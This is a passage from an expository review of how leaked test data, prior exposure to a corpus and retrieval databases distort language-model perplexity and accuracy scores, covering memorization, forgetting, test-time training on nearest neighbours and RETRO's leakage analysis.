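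The measured drop also depends on the baseline. Wei and colleagues compare inserted and omitted passages within one model. Both benefit equally from anything the model learned about such text in general, so the comparison excludes that benefit. Such a benefit can occur, since the models with insertions gave higher probability even to omitted biographies than the models without insertions did. Schaeffer and colleagues compare a model that saw the test set with one that saw none of it, so their drop includes the benefit.

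Finally, *HUBBLE* spreads its exposures over many more training tokens. With one copy of MATH in the training data, each problem appeared once in at most 6.9 billion tokens, while a passage inserted once in *HUBBLE* appeared once in 100 or 500 billion.

### Number of copies or share of the training data?

A model memorizes a passage less when the same number of copies is spread through more training text. Wei and colleagues inserted identical material into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. At the same number of copies, the 8B model trained on the larger corpus memorized less than the one trained on the smaller.

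Schaeffer and colleagues found the same dilution when they trained their models for up to 16 times as long on fresh text. Longer training lowered test loss, as it normally does, when the training data contained few copies of the test set, but raised it when there were many. The effect reversed at 32 copies for the 34-million-parameter model and at a single copy for the 93-million-parameter one. A contaminated model's perplexity on the leaked test can therefore rise even as the model improves.

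*The Contamination Paradox* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, offers an explanation. It proposes that memorization depends on a model's capacity (its number of parameters) and its incentive (how much memorizing the test set would reduce its total training loss). Memorizing a test set that makes up 1% of the training data would reduce the loss a lot, while memorizing one that makes up a millionth would barely change it.

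Share alone doesn't determine how much a model memorizes. In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) kept the ratio of leaked examples to Wikipedia text at one to ten while increasing the amounts of both, and memorization still rose with the number of copies. They studied BERT, an older kind of model that fills in blanks, and used far more leakage than a web corpus would normally contain. Still, the result is a reason not to treat ten copies in a billion tokens as equivalent to a thousand copies in a hundred billion.

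### Does rewording remove the effect?

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested their models on two altered versions of the MATH problems. One changed the wording and kept the numbers, and the other did the reverse. Accuracy fell back to the clean baseline, no matter how many copies of the original problems a model had seen. They take this as strong evidence that the models had memorized the solutions rather than learned mathematics. That is a convincing explanation of the high scores on the original problems, but the clean baseline was at most 0.04%, or two problems in 5,000, so the test could not have detected a small gain in ability. It also measured accuracy, so it doesn't show how much of the fall in perplexity would remain if the wording changed.

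Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases and tested them on the originals. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, the models did no better than guessing. On the invented biographies, the 8B model still picked the right missing fact 89% of the time, compared with 100% after training on exact copies.

Models can also use facts learned in fine-tuning when a task is reworded. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned models on arbitrary pairs of a code and a correct value, repeating each pair 32 times. Across two models and two kinds of programming task, exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points on the original tasks and by 3.2 to 10.3 points on paraphrases.

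These results are consistent with each other if models learn wording from exact repetition and facts from varied repetition. Perplexity is calculated from every token, and most tokens in a passage are wording. Training on a paraphrase of a test document should therefore improve predictions mainly for the few tokens that state a name, a date or a result, and should lower perplexity much less than training on the document itself. None of the three studies measured this directly.

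### Forgetting

A model can also forget a leaked text. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into the training data of small models. They repeated some questions up to 144 times and held out 10,000 others for comparison. In one experiment, a 124-million-parameter model saw the leaked questions only early in training, between one and two times the Chinchilla amount of data. The gap in loss between leaked and held-out questions peaked at the end of that period and then shrank. After training on fresh text equal to another five times the Chinchilla amount, the model was no more accurate on the leaked questions, even those it had seen 144 times, than on the held-out ones.

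Bordt and colleagues call this complete forgetting, but they define forgetting by accuracy. Loss on a leaked question can stay lower without changing which answer the model ranks highest, so perplexity may recover more slowly than accuracy. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replicates the pattern of forgetting, except that the effect of 144 repetitions was still statistically significant after five times the Chinchilla amount. It attributes the remaining effect to differences between the groups of questions rather than to contamination.

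Fresh text seems to be essential for closing the gap in loss completely. When Bordt and colleagues continued training on the same 100 million tokens repeatedly, the gap levelled off above zero.

Part of the mechanism is weight decay, a setting that makes the training program shrink all of a model's weights slightly at every step. If γ is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − γλ. An update made at step s therefore keeps only this fraction of its original size at a later step t:

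$$(1-\gamma_{s+1}\lambda)\times(1-\gamma_{s+2}\lambda)\times\cdots\times(1-\gamma_{t}\lambda)$$

In their experiments, models forgot leaked questions faster than this fraction shrank. Stronger weight decay sped up the forgetting, though models also forgot without any weight decay. Schaeffer and colleagues set weight decay to zero, while Wei and colleagues used 0.1. This difference may be another reason single copies had a clearer effect on the MATH models.

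Timing matters for the same reason. Wei and colleagues trained versions of the 1B model with the insertions confined to one part of training. The finished model had not memorized the insertions when they all came in the first quarter, but when they all came in the last quarter, it had memorized more than a model trained with them spread throughout.

Bordt and colleagues got a slightly different result. Questions spread evenly through training had a stronger effect than questions seen mostly near the end. But they placed their questions at random positions, so the "late" ones only tended to fall near the end, whereas *HUBBLE* put every copy in the final quarter.

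Forgetting also explains how both studies can be right about heavy repetition. The 1B *HUBBLE* model trained on about 22 times the Chinchilla amount of data, far beyond the point at which the small model had forgotten its 144 copies. Its loss still separated passages inserted 256 times from passages that were never inserted almost perfectly, because the copies appeared until the end of training and the model never had a long stretch of fresh text in which to forget them.

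### Corpora of trillions of tokens

The training data for the Llama 3 models contained about 15 trillion tokens. One copy of the MATH test set would be less than a ten-millionth of that. The corpus would need about 2,200 copies to match the share that one copy had in the 344-million-parameter model's training data. If only share mattered, a single copy would have no visible effect on perplexity.

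But large models memorize more from each exposure, so the number of tokens per parameter is probably a better guide than the size of the corpus. Bordt and colleagues found some support for this in two OLMo models, whose training data and checkpoints are public. Training the 7B model four times on each of four benchmarks raised its accuracy on them by an average of 17 percentage points. It lost 87% of that gain during the next 13% of its remaining training. The 1B model's forgetting curve matched the 7B model's when the researchers allowed the 7B model 5.9 times as many tokens, the ratio of the two models' sizes.

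Llama 3's fifteen trillion training tokens are more than ten times the Chinchilla amount for the 70B model but less than twice the amount for the 405B model. In the experiments with a 124-million-parameter model, 12 copies of the test text spread through training raised accuracy by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount and had no detectable effect at fifteen times. If the pattern holds in models thousands of times larger, which nobody has tested, a dozen copies would matter for the 405B model.

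Bordt and colleagues also used the weight-decay formula to estimate how much training data large models forget. They conclude that by the end of training, OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B only the first 10%. A test text that appeared in the remaining 90% of Llama 3 405B's data could therefore still be lowering the model's perplexity.

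## Why does adaptation help less when a model has already seen the corpus?

Overlap also distorts tests of adaptation, which means further fitting a pretrained model to the text at hand. Researchers usually judge an adaptation method by how much it lowers perplexity, and the result can depend heavily on which model they adapt. One method from 2023 briefly retrains a model for every test document. On code, it cut GPT-2 Large's bits per byte by about three quarters but GPT-Neo's by only a quarter, and on mathematics problems it made GPT-Neo slightly worse. GPT-2 Large was trained on web pages, whereas GPT-Neo was trained on the Pile, which supplied both the test documents and the text for the retraining.

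Testing only one model might have led a researcher to drop the method, if that model was GPT-Neo, or to expect similar savings from every model, if it was GPT-2 Large.

### Test-time training on nearest neighbours

Hardt and Sun (2023), in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, built the method on a searchable copy of the Pile's training split, which holds about 210 million sequences of text. The search relies on an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers (here 1,024 of them) so that similar texts get similar lists. For each test document, the system works through five steps:

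1. The embedding model converts the test document into its list of numbers.
2. The system fetches the training sequences with the closest lists, up to 50 of them. These are the nearest neighbours.
3. The language model takes one gradient step on each neighbour, starting with the nearest. A gradient step is a small change to the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on that text fastest.
4. The adapted model scores the test document.
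5. The system restores the original weights before the next document.

If a neighbour is longer than the model's maximum input, the system cuts it into chunks and takes one step on each. The embedding model reads only the beginning of a long text, so the neighbours of a book are texts that resemble its opening pages.

Hardt and Sun report that training on neighbours from farthest to nearest worked significantly worse than the reverse. They suggest that it helps to take the largest step on the most relevant text. But when Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues (2024) reversed the order in *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time*, the final score did not change, so the order may matter only in some set-ups.

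The database leaves out the Pile's validation and test splits, but about 4% of sampled validation documents still had a near-exact match in it. According to Hardt and Sun, GPT-2's training data roughly matched the Pile's web pages but not sources such as GitHub, so a neighbour full of code is mostly new text for GPT-2. EleutherAI trained GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on the entire Pile, so every neighbour was already in its training data.

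### Results for three models

Zhou, Lindqvist and Li (2025), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated part of the experiment with 20 neighbours per document to save computing time. The table gives each model's bits per byte after adaptation as a percentage of its bits per byte before. A figure above 100% means adaptation made the model worse. The dash marks a result that Hardt and Sun published only in a chart.

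| Test text | Model | Hardt and Sun, 50 neighbours | Zhou and colleagues, 20 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | GPT-2 | 36% | 51% |
| GitHub code | GPT-2 Large | 26% | 27% |
| GitHub code | GPT-Neo | 75% | 73% (unfinished) |
| EuroParl | GPT-2 | 59% | 68% |
| EuroParl | GPT-2 Large | 59% | 65% |
| EuroParl | GPT-Neo | 101% | 113% |
| DM Mathematics | GPT-2 | – | 75% |
| DM Mathematics | GPT-2 Large | 70% | 72% |
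| DM Mathematics | GPT-Neo | 101% | 101% |

The reproduction's run of GPT-Neo on GitHub hit its time limit after 2,867 of 3,639 documents. The original run gave almost the same percentage, so the missing fifth would probably not have changed the result much. The 113% on EuroParl, which contains proceedings of the European Parliament in several languages, is less certain. That test had only 31 documents, compared with 384 in the mathematics test, so a few bad ones could have moved the average.

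Zhou and colleagues attribute the differences from the original to the smaller number of neighbours. They also describe starting their search server with only one of the 30 files in the training split. If the runs searched only that file, the neighbours would also have been less similar to the test documents.

Still, the two sets of results agree that adaptation helped the GPT-2 models more than it helped GPT-Neo. On EuroParl and the mathematics problems, the GPT-2 models needed 25% to 41% fewer bits after adaptation, while GPT-Neo needed slightly more than before.

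### Absolute gains, relative gains and final scores

How much less GPT-Neo gained depends on how one counts. On GitHub code, Zhou and colleagues report these scores in bits per byte, with GPT-Neo's final score calculated here as 73% of its starting score:

| | GPT-2 Large | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 1.954 | 0.424 |
| After adaptation | 0.527 | about 0.31 |
| Absolute gain | 1.427 | about 0.11 |
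| Relative gain | 73% | 27% |

GPT-2 Large's absolute gain is more than twelve times GPT-Neo's. GPT-Neo could not have matched it, because even predicting every byte perfectly would have gained it only 0.424. Comparing absolute gains therefore favours the model that starts out worse.

Relative gains don't fully correct for this, because they treat zero as the best possible score. Some of any program is unpredictable, such as the names its author chose, so the lowest attainable score is above zero. By relative gain, GPT-2 Large improved nearly three times as much as GPT-Neo. If the lowest attainable score were 0.25 bits per byte, GPT-2 Large would have removed 1.427 of a removable 1.704 bits per byte, or 84%, and GPT-Neo 0.114 of 0.174, or 66%. The ratio between them would then be only about 1.3. The true minimum is unknown, so we can't tell how much of the apparent difference is real.

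Relative gains also depend on the unit of measurement. Perplexity per byte is 2 raised to the number of bits per byte, so a given absolute reduction in bits per byte always lowers perplexity per byte by the same percentage. GPT-Neo's 27% reduction in bits per byte is an 8% reduction in perplexity per byte, while GPT-2 Large's 73% reduction becomes 63%.

GPT-Neo has the better final score, at 0.31 against 0.527 for GPT-2 Large. Someone who wants to predict GitHub files and has the database available should choose GPT-Neo. But that ranking doesn't show how much the method helped GPT-2 Large, and it can't show which model has the better design, because GPT-Neo is also larger and was trained on more code.

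Hardt and Sun instead compare adapted GPT-2 Large with unadapted GPT-Neo, and conclude that test-time training can recover most of the gains of pretraining a model twice as large on the full dataset. That is a fair description for GitHub code, where adaptation closes 93% of the original gap between the two models in the reproduction's figures. But only GPT-2 Large has access to the Pile at test time, so part of its gain comes from exposure that GPT-Neo already had. Adaptation therefore helps less when a model has already been trained on the Pile.

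### What a gradient step can and can't add

A little calculus shows why. Let g be the gradient of the loss on a neighbour, g* the gradient of the loss on the test text, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. After one step on the neighbour, the loss on the test text changes by approximately

$$\Delta \approx -\eta\, g\cdot g_* + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^2\, g^{\top}H_*\,g$$

The first term is the benefit, and Hübotter and colleagues (2024) give the same approximation. It is large when changes that help with the neighbour also help with the test text. The second term comes from the next order of the same expansion. H* describes how sharply the loss on the test text curves, and near a good fit this term usually raises that loss.

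A model that has trained on little code must learn many of the same things for every program, such as to expect brackets, indentation and common keywords. The gradients of almost any two programs therefore point partly in the same direction, so a gradient step on one also improves predictions on the other. Training on hundreds of gigabytes of data that include a lot of code removes most of that shared component. The rest is specific to each program, such as the function names of one library, so training on a neighbour helps only if it shares those details.

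This explanation, often called saturation, requires only source overlap. GPT-Neo would have learned the common features of code from any large sample of GitHub, even one that contained none of the neighbours. The explanation also fits the differences between test texts. Code files often share specific details with their neighbours, and adaptation still helped GPT-Neo on them. DM Mathematics consists of computer-generated school-level problems, so once a model has learned the templates, the remaining uncertainty is mostly about the numbers, which differ from problem to problem. However, this account of the differences was proposed after the results were known, and neither team tested it directly.

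If GPT-Neo already predicts a neighbour well because it trained on it, the neighbour's gradient may contain little useful information. This explanation depends on the model remembering the neighbours it trained on. Bordt and colleagues found that models forget much of their early training data, which suggests that many repeated neighbours may be almost as useful as new text.

Adapting a model on data it has already seen can still help. Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *Specialization after Generalization*, trained a network to recognize handwritten digits, then retrained its last layer for each test image on similar images from the same training set. The error rate fell from 1.43% to 0.99%. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the same procedure raised accuracy from 78.33% to 79.39%. These are image classifiers, so the size of the effect may not carry over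 to text. But GPT-Neo also gained about a quarter on GitHub code from neighbours that were all in its training data.

The neighbours can also contain the same information. In the 2024 paper, Hübotter and colleagues give the example of a question about Michael Jordan's age and number of children. The two nearest neighbours both give his age, one through his date of birth, and neither mentions children. Their alternative, SIFT, chooses each new text by how much it would reduce uncertainty about the test text, given the texts already chosen.

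Training Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, on 50 nearest neighbours reduced its bits per byte on GitHub code to 80.8% of the starting value, while 50 steps on texts chosen by SIFT reduced it to 46.5%. Phi-3 therefore had more left to learn from the database than its modest gain from nearest neighbours suggested. Nobody has published the same comparison for GPT-Neo, so part of its small gain could be due to a poor choice of neighbours.

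Adaptation can make a well-fitted model worse when the harm from disturbing it, which the formula subtracts from the benefit, is larger than the benefit. Suppose a step on a neighbour gives an unexposed model a benefit of 0.10 nats and does 0.02 nats of harm, so the loss falls by 0.08. If exposure shrinks the benefit to 0.01 and leaves the harm unchanged, the loss rises by 0.01.

The optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) may add to the problem. Hardt and Sun used Adam, which scales the change to each weight by the recent size of its gradients, so a small gradient doesn't lead to a correspondingly small step. A model that already fits a neighbour well may therefore change about as much as one that fits it poorly.

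To measure the damage from narrow training, Hübotter and colleagues also took 50 steps on the single nearest neighbour. Over the whole test sample, bits per byte rose to 133% of the starting value for GPT-2, 153% for GPT-2 Large and 257% for Phi-3. The Phi-3 figure is not strictly comparable, because the researchers used a higher learning rate for that model and trained only a LoRA add-on, which has under 1% as many parameters as the model itself. The two GPT-2 figures show that narrow training can damage a model that has not trained on the Pile. Earlier exposure to the corpus matters because it removes the benefit of adaptation that would otherwise outweigh the damage.

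### Could model size explain it?

The GPT-2 results offer little support for the idea that GPT-Neo gained less because it is larger (1.3 billion parameters, compared with 774 million for GPT-2 Large). In both the original experiment and the reproduction, GPT-2 Large gained at least as much as GPT-2, which is less than a sixth of its size.

The 2024 experiments by Hübotter and colleagues extend the comparison to Phi-3. These are their results with 50 nearest neighbours, again as a percentage of bits per byte before adaptation:

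| Test text | GPT-2 | GPT-2 Large | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 42.1% | 42.8% | 80.8% |
| Stack Exchange | 78.2% | 84.6% | 98.7% |
| Wikipedia | 66.3% | 71.5% | 85.5% |
| DM Mathematics | 69.6% | 72.2% | 75.5% |
| Court opinions | 64.1% | 67.4% | 67.8% |
| Whole sample | 78.3% | 80.6% | 91.6% |

Here GPT-2 Large gained only about two percentage points less than GPT-2 over the whole sample. Phi-3's results vary much more by source. It gained far less than the GPT-2 models on code and almost nothing on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, but nearly as much as they did on mathematics and court opinions. If size alone explained why GPT-Neo gained nothing on mathematics, Phi-3, which is almost three times as large, should have gained nothing either.

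One would expect this uneven pattern if Phi-3 had trained on a lot of code and technical questions but few court opinions. Microsoft has not released the training data, so this remains a guess. The Phi-3 test also used only about 180 documents across more than a dozen kinds of text, so some of these percentages must be based on a handful of documents.

Size does seem to matter over a wider range. In the 2025 study, Hübotter and colleagues applied test-time training to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Every size improved on the Pile's test split, but larger models improved less.

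They explain this by capacity. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so it stores them on top of one another, and they interfere. Suppose that the correct output depends on d₁ concepts and the model has only d₂ features. In an example they constructed, a single set of output weights fitted to all the data has an average squared error of

$$1-\frac{d_2}{d_1}$$

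where 1 is the error of always answering zero. With 4,096 concepts and 512 features, the error is 0.875. Any one text involves only a few concepts, however. Output weights fitted to k similar texts have to get only those right, and under the assumptions of the theory their squared error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\sigma^2\, s\,\log(d_1/s)}{k}$$

Here, s is the number of concepts active in a text and σ² is the amount of noise in the data. Adding concepts to the world hardly raises this error, while adding sufficiently similar neighbours lowers it. As a model grows, d₂ approaches d₁ and the error of the general-purpose weights disappears, so adaptation has no error left to correct.

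An experiment with ImageNet supports the assumption that a few concepts are enough. A neighbourhood of 50 images activated about 180 of 4,096 estimated concepts, but a classifier restricted to about 40 of them did as well as an unrestricted one. Adapting to one image can also make a model worse at others. The researchers took ten sets of weights, each adapted to a single handwritten digit, and applied them to the whole digit test set. Accuracy was 36%, compared with 99% for the original network. In the same test on ImageNet, accuracy fell only from 78% to 77%.

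Greater capacity can therefore also shrink the gains, even when models have had the same exposure to the corpus. The effects of capacity and exposure are hard to separate in practice because larger models also memorize more of their training data. But capacity alone probably doesn't explain GPT-Neo's results on EuroParl and mathematics, because the largest Qwen2.5 model in the study is more than five times its size and still improved. This comparison is loose, since the Qwen2.5 figures are averages over the whole Pile.

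### Could context length or learning rate explain it?

Hardt and Sun ran GPT-Neo with inputs of up to 2,048 tokens and the GPT-2 models with about half that. A longer input lets a model use more of the test document, which leaves less for the neighbours to add. A longer maximum input also reduces the number of gradient steps, because the system splits long neighbours into chunks of that length. A 4,096-token neighbour gives GPT-Neo two steps and GPT-2 about four.

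These effects are real but probably small. In the reproduction, most of GPT-2's improvement on GitHub code came from the first five neighbours, so it would have improved almost as much with half as many steps.

The learning rate is a more serious problem for the original experiment. Hardt and Sun used the default settings, which were 0.00002 for both GPT-2 models and 0.000005 for GPT-Neo. A learning rate a quarter as large could by itself explain GPT-Neo's smaller gain.

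Zhou and colleagues list the lower learning rate for both GPT-2 Large and GPT-Neo. GPT-2 Large's perplexity fell to 27% of its starting value on code and 65% on EuroParl, while GPT-Neo's fell to 73% on code and rose to 113% on EuroParl. If the list is correct, the learning rate is not the main reason for the difference.

Three details cast some doubt on the list. It describes the settings as the original defaults, but Hardt and Sun give a different learning rate for GPT-2 Large. It also gives GPT-2 Large a maximum input of 2,048 tokens, twice what GPT-2 models accept. Finally, GPT-2's result on code got much worse when only the number of neighbours was reduced, yet GPT-2 Large's barely changed with fewer than half the neighbours and supposedly a quarter of the learning rate.

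Using the same learning rate for two models is not necessarily fair either. In the toy example above, a step with a benefit of 0.01 nats and a harm of 0.02 made the exposed model worse. With a quarter of the learning rate, the benefit falls to 0.0025, but the harm falls to 0.00125 because it depends on the square of the rate, so the step now helps. GPT-Neo's 101% and 113% therefore show only that adaptation failed at one setting. It might still help at another, and trying several learning rates would be an easy way to find out.

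### Comparing sources within one model

One way to avoid all three problems is to look at a single model's results on different texts, because its size, maximum input and learning rate then stay the same. Hardt and Sun published GPT-2 Large's scores for every part of the Pile:

| Test text | Before | After | After as % of before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 1.95 | 0.51 | 26% |
| Enron emails | 1.44 | 0.72 | 50% |
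| EuroParl | 1.96 | 1.15 | 59% |
| Common Crawl web pages | 0.96 | 0.88 | 92% |
| OpenWebText2 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 93% |
| Books3 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 97% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 1.21 | 1.18 | 98% |
| BookCorpus2 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 104% |

Adaptation helped GPT-2 Large only a little on the two collections of web pages, which resemble its training data, but a great deal on code, emails and parliamentary debates. Saturation predicts this pattern, and differences between models can't be the cause because these results all come from one model.

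The results on books don't fit this pattern. GPT-2 was trained on web pages, yet adaptation helped it even less on books than on web pages, and made it worse on BookCorpus2. The most likely reason is how the system chooses neighbours, since a text that resembles the opening of a novel may help little with the rest of it. A small gain can therefore come from unhelpful neighbours as well as from a familiar corpus, and the percentage alone isn't enough to tell which.

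Hübotter and colleagues (2024) noticed that gains tend to be larger on sources that make up a small share of the Pile. They suggest that a source's share of the Pile roughly reflects how common similar text was in GPT-2's training data. This is a crude measure, and GitHub is a large exception. It is one of the Pile's bigger sources, yet GPT-2 gained more on it than on almost any other.

### A model whose training data is secret

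Zhou and colleagues also tested a distilled Qwen model, which DeepSeek made by training a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on the output of its larger reasoning model, R1. On DM Mathematics, adaptation cut the distilled model's bits per byte to 78% of the starting value.

This is the best-matched comparison with GPT-Neo in either study. The two models are about the same size, and the researchers used the same 384 documents for both and list the same learning rate, maximum input and number of neighbours. GPT-Neo finished at 101%, so none of those settings can explain why it didn't improve.

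The Qwen model may have trained on DM Mathematics even though it gained 22% on it. GPT-Neo gained about a quarter on the Pile's code, which it is known to have trained on. The Qwen model may also have seen such problems early in training and forgotten them, or trained on so many other texts that the problems had little effect.

Distillation may also explain the gain. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning and chat shifted the model's predictions away from the plain lists of problems in DM Mathematics. A few gradient steps on such lists could shift them back, even if the original Qwen2.5 had learned the format well. Running the same test on the original Qwen2.5 would show how much of the gain is due to distillation.

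### Continued pretraining on one domain

Researchers observed a similar pattern before test-time training became popular, with a much slower kind of adaptation called domain-adaptive pretraining. This method continues a model's original training on a large collection of text from one field and changes the model permanently.

In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) adapted RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words. They trained four copies, each on a different collection, for 12,500 steps, or about one pass. They then measured each copy's loss on held-out documents of the same kind. RoBERTa uses the words on both sides of a gap, so the exponential of its loss is not perplexity in the usual sense, but the last column can be read the same way.

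| Domain | Loss before | Loss after | Change in exponential of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 1.32 | 0.99 | −28% |
| Computer science papers | 1.63 | 1.34 | −25% |
| Amazon reviews | 2.10 | 1.93 | −16% |
| News | 1.08 | 1.16 | +8% |

News was the only one of the four domains already in RoBERTa's training data, and the only one on which the loss rose. All four copies began as the same model and trained for the same number of steps, so model size and training procedure can't explain the difference. The amount of text doesn't explain it either, since adaptation helped with only 11 GB of reviews but not with 39 GB of news.

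Gururangan and colleagues also compared the most frequent words in each domain with those in text like RoBERTa's training data. Adaptation helped most on the two kinds of academic paper, which were the least similar to that text. But it also helped on reviews, which shared much of their vocabulary with that text, so word overlap is only a rough guide to how much a model has left to learn.

Further training on news could still help despite the higher loss. Continuing RoBERTa's training on the unlabelled text of a particular task raised its score on sorting news stories by topic from 93.9 to 94.5, while training on general news left it at 93.9. The difference is small but several times the variation between runs. On a second task, detecting one-sided political articles, task-specific training raised the score from 86.6 to 90.4, though a test set of 65 articles is too small to make much of this.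 A model that has already seen a domain as a whole seems able to gain from narrower text, which is also the idea behind training on nearest neighbours.

Loss on news may also have risen partly because RoBERTa forgot articles it had memorized. RoBERTa's makers never released its training data, which may have included some of the held-out news articles.

### Fine-tuning after the test text has leaked

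In experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, this kind of forgetting was strong enough to reverse the apparent effect of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on MATH's training problems lowered the test loss only for models that had trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test set. With 10 copies it made no difference, and with more than 10 it raised the loss.

Loss was also measured on the same problems with new numbers, which none of the models had trained on, to find out whether the heavily exposed models had learned anything. Fine-tuning lowered that loss in 14 of 17 conditions, by as much as 2.8 nats. The models were getting better at predicting mathematics in general while forgetting the leaked solutions, and the forgetting had the larger effect on the original test when models had seen more than 10 copies.

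Source overlap mostly reduces the benefit of adaptation, but text overlap can make a useful method look harmful, because the model starts with an artificially low loss that any further training tends to raise. The threshold of 10 copies comes from models of at most 344 million parameters and a single test set, so it could be quite different for larger models.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that a drop in test accuracy after fine-tuning may be a sign that a model is forgetting leaked test problems. A rise in loss alone is too ambiguous to be evidence of a leak. GPT-Neo's loss rose on EuroParl and mathematics even though it had trained only on the Pile's training split, and GPT-2 Large's loss rose on BookCorpus2, a collection OpenAI did not use to train it.

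## Can retrieval or test-time training bring the test text in at evaluation?

A model trained on none of a test document's text can still receive a copy of the document during evaluation. Test-time training and similar methods fetch text from a retrieval database, and if the database contains the test document, they may well fetch it.

A copy of a test document in the retrieval database can lower a model's score after adaptation, which makes adaptation appear to help more. Exposure during pretraining has the opposite effect because it lowers the score before adaptation. One leaked document can have both effects. If the Pile's training split contains a near-duplicate of a test document, GPT-Neo has already trained on it, which may have lowered its starting score. GPT-2 trains on it only at test time, when any benefit counts as a gain from the method. This widens the gap between the two models'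 gains, even though both have trained on the same text by the end.

### One model, five databases

The clearest case is RETRO, the model introduced in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021). RETRO processes text in chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, it searches a database for similar chunks and uses them, along with the 64 tokens that followed each one in its source document, to predict the next chunk. If the database contains a copy of the test document, those following tokens may be exactly the ones RETRO has to predict.

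Borgeaud and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing every training document whose 13-grams (runs of 13 consecutive tokens) had a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 or more with those of a test document. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct runs two documents share, divided by the total number of distinct runs across both. They also removed the validation and test articles of WikiText-103 (the version of WikiText with 103 million training tokens) from their copy of Wikipedia.

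They then trained a transformer on WikiText-103's training split, added retrieval layers, and trained those layers with Wikipedia as the database. They tested this one model with five databases. MassiveText is a private collection of web pages, books, news, code and Wikipedia articles.

| Retrieval database | Tokens in database | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original transformer) | – | 22.96 |
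| Wikipedia | 4 billion | 18.97 |
| 1% of MassiveText | 18 billion | 20.33 |
| 10% of MassiveText | 179 billion | 14.95 |
| C4 | 174 billion | 10.23 |
| All of MassiveText | 1,792 billion | 3.92 |

The model's weights were the same with every database, so the fall in perplexity from 18.97 to 3.92 comes entirely from what the system could retrieve. Borgeaud and colleagues state that the lowest figure is partly due to overlap that their deduplication missed. For overlap to explain the whole fall of 1.58 nats per token, copied tokens would have to make up roughly 54% of the test set, assuming that the model predicted them perfectly and that they would otherwise have been of average difficulty. A bigger database also contains more useful text that isn't copied, so the true share of copied tokens is probably lower.

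The C4 result also looks suspicious. C4 is about the same size as the 10% sample of MassiveText, but it gave a much lower test perplexity. With every other database, and with no database, the model's perplexity was slightly higher on the test set than on the validation set. With C4 it was lower, at 10.23 on the test set and 12.87 on the validation set. Perhaps more of the test articles happened to have copies in C4.

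The start of at least one validation article, Wikipedia's article on the actor Daniel Radcliffe, appears almost word for word in C4, and RETRO's loss fell sharply on the matching chunks.

A web page can reproduce a whole article and still pass the filter. If the page adds an equal amount of other text, the article accounts for only half of the runs on the page, so the similarity is 0.5 and the page stays in the database. Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, found that the Jaccard rule was not enough by itself, so they also removed any retrieved document that shared 32 consecutive words with the test text. They describe this extra rule as critical for catching near-identical documents.

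### Bits per byte on the chunks that aren't copied

Because some leakage was likely to remain, Borgeaud and colleagues devised a way to measure its effect. It works for any language model, including one without retrieval:

1. Cut the evaluation text into chunks of at most 64 tokens.
2. For each chunk, fetch its ten nearest neighbours from the training data, each up to 128 tokens long.
3. Find the longest unbroken run of tokens that the chunk shares with any of the ten. Call its length s.
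4. Divide s by the chunk's length m to get the overlap ratio, r = s/m. A ratio of 0 means that the chunk and its neighbours have no token in common, and 1 means that a neighbour contains the entire chunk.
5. Choose a threshold α and compute bits per byte using only the chunks whose ratio is at or below it.

In symbols,

$$\text{bpb}(\alpha)=\frac{\sum_{C:\,r(C)\le\alpha}\ell(C)}{\sum_{C:\,r(C)\le\alpha}N(C)}$$

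where ℓ(C) is the model's negative log-probability for chunk C, in bits, and N(C) is the number of bytes in the chunk. At α = 1, every chunk counts and the result is the ordinary score. At α = 0.125, a full-length chunk counts only if it shares no run longer than 8 tokens with its neighbours.

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of a test set consists of new chunks with ratios below 0.125, and the other 20% consists of copied chunks with ratios near 1. A model without retrieval scores 0.90 bits per byte on the new chunks and 0.80 on the copied ones. With retrieval, the scores are 0.85 and 0.15.

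| Chunks counted (invented figures) | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| r ≤ 0.125 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| All | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.17 |

Both models' scores fall, which means they improve, as α rises and more copied chunks enter the calculation. The score falls by 0.14 with retrieval and by only 0.02 without it, so the model with retrieval benefits far more from the copies. The gain on new text is the gap between the models at the lowest α. This gap is 0.05, less than a third of the gain suggested by the ordinary score.

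A downward slope in the model without retrieval doesn't prove that it memorized anything, because copied text may also be easier to predict. The difference between the two slopes is therefore more informative than either slope alone.

On C4 and WikiText-103, Borgeaud and colleagues found downward slopes for both kinds of model, with steeper ones for RETRO. On Curation Corpus, a set of article summaries with no leakage by design, retrieval gave a roughly constant gain at every threshold. RETRO also kept an advantage on all three datasets when only chunks with ratios up to 0.125 counted. Borgeaud and colleagues concluded that "only a modest fraction of the gains" came from test-set leakage.

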